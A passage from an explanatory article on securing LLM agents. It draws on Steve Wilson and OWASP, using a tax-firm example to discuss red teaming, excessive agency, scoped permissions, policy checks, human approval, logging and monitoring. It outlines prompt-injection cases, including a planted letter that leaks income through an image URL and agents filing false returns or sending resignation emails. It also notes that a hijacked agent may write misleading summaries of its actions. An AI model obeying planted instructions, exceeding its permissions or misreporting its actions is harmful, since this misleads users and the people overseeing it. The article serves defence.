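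Automated tools make it practical to test again after each change. Wilson mentioned the open-source program Garak to ITSPmagazine, and OWASP recommends Microsoft's PyRIT. These tools send large numbers of hostile prompts and score the replies. Developers who use the same set of attacks each time can compare the new results with the old ones. OWASP cautions that the tools vary widely in how well they judge whether an attack succeeded, so a person still has to review the scores.

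A fixed set of attacks can also give a misleading score, because the developers can adjust the prompt until every saved attack fails without making the application safer against anything else. To guard against this, the red team can keep some attacks hidden from the developers and continue writing new ones. A sensible routine for the tax firm might be to run the saved attacks after every change and bring the human testers back whenever the assistant gets a new tool or access to new data.

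## Limiting, checking and monitoring agents when guardrails fail

A new tool also increases the harm a successful attack can do. When the tax firm's assistant only answers questions, an attacker who fools it gets a bad answer or a leaked figure. If the assistant can file returns too, the attacker may get it to file a false one under a customer's name.

Wilson's emphasis has shifted as LLM applications have become agents. In 2024 he talked a lot about filtering the model's inputs and outputs. In September 2026, when OWASP announced that year's Top 10, he said that security should be designed on the assumption that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

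### HAL and the life support

OWASP calls the underlying mistake excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than the team can trust it with. Wilson said in Las Vegas that the entry was controversial in 2023 because nobody was building true agents yet.

Wilson's favorite example is the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL, controls every system on board without needing anyone's permission, and it kills most of the crew by switching off their life support. Wilson blames the product manager for giving HAL access to life support with no human in the loop. He considers that decision bad product management first and a security failure second.

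Wilson advises against giving a model a job it can't be trusted with. People often ask him whether this is just least privilege, the rule that each piece of software gets only the permissions its job requires. "Kind of a little bit," he answers. Least privilege takes the job as given, so if HAL's job includes running the life support, HAL still gets the controls.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Removing surplus functions and permissions is close to ordinary least privilege, so Wilson's distinction matters mainly for autonomy. An assistant that files tax returns needs permission to file them, but the firm could instead have it prepare the return and let the customer file it.

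Wilson doesn't offer a threshold for trust, and the right one depends on the job. If an agent gets one task in 1,000 wrong, sorting 20,000 letters leaves 20 in the wrong folder for somebody to move, while filing 20,000 tax returns leaves 20 customers with a problem with the tax office. Wilson told SecureW2's *Be Water* (2026) that Exabeam had shipped tightly scoped agents for 18 months and gradually widened what they may do as each use proved reliable. He said on Alice that he tells people they're crazy when they say they are automating all the humans out of a security operations center.

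### Four controls between the model and the damage

After a team decides what an agent's job is, it still has to contain the agent if it goes wrong. In a 2026 column for Unite.AI, which Constantin summarizes, Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's scoped identity, a policy check between the model and the systems it acts on, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

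Replacing general connectors with read-only tools limits what an agent can do. A general connector to an email account might let an agent read, send and delete messages, even if it only needs to find a letter from an employer. The Atlas agent that resigned on a user's behalf couldn't have done so without a tool for sending email. Read-only access protects records from changes, but data can still leak. In the red team's letter attack on the tax assistant, the lookup tool only read data, but the income figure leaked through the web address of an image.

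The tax firm adopted the second control, the user's identity, after that attack, when it had the database refuse requests for anyone else's return. This control still leaves the user's own files exposed, as in the Copilot attack, so the agent's permissions also need to be scoped more narrowly than the user's. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief says one of the most dangerous behaviors he sees is users giving agents their own full permissions.

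Wilson seemed to give different advice when he told SecureW2 that a coding agent should have its own credentials rather than use the developer's, so that the company can tell the agent and the developer apart and set different rules for each. A company can follow both recommendations by giving the agent a separate credential that is tied to one user and carries only some of that user's permissions. The tax assistant's credential might allow it to read one customer's latest return for half an hour. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs that such credentials should expire quickly and be easy to revoke.

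The third control is a program that receives every action the model requests and decides whether to carry it out. When the tax assistant tries to email a document, the program compares the address with the one on the customer's account and refuses if they differ. Unlike an injection detector, it doesn't have to determine whether text is hostile. Hayes argues for this kind of control because nobody can guarantee how a model will respond, but ordinary code can apply a permission the same way every time.

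The same program can limit how much an agent does. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can set off hundreds of operations, and that an agent stuck in a loop can use up a budget without any attacker. He recommends limits on steps and tool calls, spending caps for each user, and an automatic cutoff. These limits are simple to write, but rules about content are harder. A false tax return with believable numbers, sent to the right tax office for the right customer, breaks none of the program's rules, so catching it is left to the fourth control, a person.

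### Tired approvers and bored watchers

Wilson is less sure about human approval than he used to be. He asked a Las Vegas audience who ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with its permission requests turned off. He told everybody to raise their hands, "because you got sick of approving every stupid little decision". Instacart's security chief also describes users who repeatedly approve requests without reading them and finally tell the agent to stop asking.

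Suppose the tax firm's agent takes 400 actions a day and an accountant spends 30 seconds approving each one. The approvals would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and nobody reads carefully for that long. If only the eight returns filed that day need approval, the accountant can spend ten minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes.

Wilson said attackers are also beginning to cause this overload on purpose by flooding the humans in the loop with requests, since people need sleep and will tire before the agents do. He didn't give an example, but the method resembles a known attack on login systems, in which someone with a stolen password triggers repeated confirmation requests until the account's owner approves one.

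His alternative is a human "on the loop". Brown (2026) explains in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* that a system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person decides, while one with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can step in. The article summarizes *Leading the Human-AI Revolution* (2025), a paper on safety-critical systems that Wilson wrote with Suzette Johnson and three others. They still keep direct approval for high-risk tasks and use supervision for lower-risk ones.

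Monitoring also has a weakness, because people's attention fades when nothing happens. Brown contrasts Uber's self-driving program with Waymo's. In Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, the software repeatedly misclassified a pedestrian and did not alert the safety driver, who was watching a video on a phone. Waymo's cars can request guidance from remote staff when a situation is unclear, such as a construction site with confusing signs.

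Waymo's design doesn't transfer easily to prompt injection. A car alerts a human when its software registers uncertainty, but an agent following a planted instruction may show none. The tax firm would have to trigger the alert from outside the model, for instance whenever a return contains a new bank account for the refund. It would also have to hold the return before sending it, perhaps for an hour, so that someone could stop it, since a return can't be recalled once sent.

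Whoever approves a return should see the actual figures and account number from the form, because an agent that has followed instructions in an attacker's letter may also write a misleading summary of what it is about to do.

### Logs and the insider-threat comparison

"You better log everything," Wilson told the Las Vegas audience, meaning everything that goes into and comes out of the model. For the tax agent, a useful log would include the customer's question, the uploaded letter, every tool request, the policy program's decision, and the name of anyone who approved an action. If a false return got through, the firm could trace it to a particular letter and look for other customers who uploaded the same one.

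Those logs would also contain the incomes of everyone who used the assistant. An attacker who got the logs could read the incomes without fooling the agent, so the firm should restrict access to the logs and delete them on a schedule. Wilson doesn't mention this risk in the talk.

Wilson wants companies to analyze the logs much as they analyze their employees' behavior. Many companies run insider-threat programs to detect staff who misuse their access or whose accounts have been stolen. On Alice, he proposed that these programs cover agents too. Exabeam already gives human users a risk score based on their activity, and he said it was working toward estimating the odds that someone has hijacked an agent.

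Suppose the tax agent normally opens one return per conversation. If it opens 40, the software can raise an alarm without knowing what the attacker wrote. But if a letter makes the agent leak one figure from the customer's own return, the activity looks normal, and a behavioral score would probably miss it.

The comparison with employees has limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out that employees can use judgment and ask for help when a task falls outside their role, while conventional software moves much faster. Agents work at the speed of software, so an alert that someone reads the next morning might come soon enough to stop an employee who copies files over several weeks, but far too late to stop an agent. A phishing email fools only some employees, whereas a thousand copies of the same agent may well all be fooled by the same message. Monitoring therefore has to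 be able to suspend an agent automatically, along with all its copies.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, would go further and put feedback ahead of control. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behavior is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He wants systems to detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt, and he thinks restricting an agent's freedom also reduces its ability to repair its own security holes. Nobody can review every behavior beforehand, but permission limits don't require that. A database account without permission to delete records blocks every deletion, including ones nobody foresaw. Learning from failure works well when failures do little harm, but a company would not want to rely on it for errors such as filing false returns.

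### Praxen and the RAISE score

Teams can also use the Praxen tool from Exabeam (2026) to check an agent's limits before it goes into use. A developer writes a "Worker Remit", a document that sets out the agent's job, the resources it may use, and its boundaries. Praxen compares this with the agent's source code, settings, logs or test reports, and lists any mismatches. If the tax assistant's remit rules out sending email but its code includes an email tool, Praxen should report this, with the evidence and the rule it breaks.

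Praxen runs as an add-on for an AI coding agent, so a language model reads the evidence. Praxen's documentation explains why two runs can give slightly different scores. Wilson's "turtles" objection to securing AI with AI also applies, especially when the evidence includes chat logs that an attacker may have partly written. A wrong report does less damage than a hijacked agent, but a good report shouldn't replace a team's own tests.

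The tool also turns the six steps of RAISE into a score. Each step gets 0 to 5 points, from "Absent" to "Exemplary". Zero trust has a weight of 25% and the other five have 15% each. The overall score is the sum of each step's points multiplied by its weight. An invented agent might score as follows:

| Step | Points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit your domain | 3 | 15% | 0.45 |
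| Balance your knowledge base | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Implement zero trust | 2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Manage your supply chain | 3 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Build an AI red team | 0 | 15% | 0.00 |
| Monitor continuously | 2 | 15% | 0.30 |
| Overall | | | 2.00 |

If the team then sets up a decent red team and raises its score on that step from 0 to 3, the overall score rises by 0.45, to 2.45. Three more points on zero trust would have added 0.75.

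According to Praxen's scoring guide, zero trust "counts double", but its 25% weight is only about 1.7 times the 15% given to each other step. The error hardly matters, since with true double weight the same agent would score 2.0 before the change and 2.43 after it. The guide also warns that an agent could score 4.0 overall with a zero on zero trust, but the highest possible score in that case is 3.75, from perfect scores on the other five steps. The warning is still sound, because 3.75 would be a very good score for an agent with no checks on its actions, and Praxen reports the six scores separately for that reason.

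Most agents in production score between 1 and 3 on the steps, according to the guide. Wilson told SecureW2 that nothing really scores well, because a general-purpose agent's job is "doing anything" and it can access everything. That criticism is fair, but the score measures how closely agents follow Wilson's own checklist. Exabeam's launch announcement includes praise from one chief executive but no figures on whether agents with higher scores have fewer incidents. For now, the list of mismatches is probably more useful to a team than the score.

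### The 2026 ranking and its incident records

OWASP has begun to compare its advice with what goes wrong in practice. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records for the 2026 Top 10 from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The incident data counts for 25% of the ranking and practitioners' votes for 75%, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the voters.

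Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the votes and the incidents match most clearly on this risk. Some of the rise could come from the new method, because the 2025 ranking didn't weigh incidents this way.

Prompt injection stayed first in OWASP's top ten, though Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent it, so few clear-cut cases reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried it, so the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

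There are good reasons to suspect poor recording. Vulnerability databases mostly cover products that many organizations use, so a vulnerability in one tax firm's assistant would rarely get an entry. Classification can also cause undercounting. If a hidden instruction makes an agent delete files, the case involves both prompt injection and excessive agency, and a classifier that picks one label will undercount the other.

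None of this shows that the hidden harm is large. A better test would compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones, which should have many more incidents if strong defenses explain the low count. Until someone runs that test, prompt injection's first place rests mostly on expert judgment and on demonstrations like the Copilot attacks. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, but Anthropic's falling attack success rates suggest the opposite, at least in its own tests.

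The tax firm can make most of its decisions without knowing the answer, because limiting what an agent can do also limits the harm from its mistakes. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that misinformation appears often in the incident records although voters ranked it low, and that wrong answers can now pass directly into other software. An agent that misreads a deduction and files the return does harm without any attacker, and an accountant who had to approve the return first could catch that error too.

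### Exabeam's interest in the advice

Exabeam makes money when companies worry about their agents. BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* describes a release built around monitoring what agents do. Exabeam presents Praxen as the pre-deployment half of a strategy and that monitoring as the other half, so the free tool also introduces companies to a paid product. But Praxen's open-source license lets anyone use it without buying anything from Exabeam, and outsiders can check its scoring rules for errors.

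The advice on permissions has the best independent support. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published guidance on adopting agents. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarizes the guidance as giving agents their own identities, starting with low-risk tasks, enforcing least privilege and human oversight, and containing damage. The guidance is close to Wilson's list, and the agencies don't sell monitoring software. Teams can also implement most of it with their existing access controls.

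The insider-threat comparison deserves more caution because it is also an argument for Exabeam's product. The company sold software for detecting suspicious behavior by people before it sold any for agents. Wilson may well be right that the methods carry over, but he gives no detection rate for hijacked agents and no count of false alarms. The tax firm could start with its own logs and a few simple alerts, such as one for any conversation in which the assistant requests a second customer's return. Before paying for more, it could ask a vendor for its detection rate and false-alarm count.
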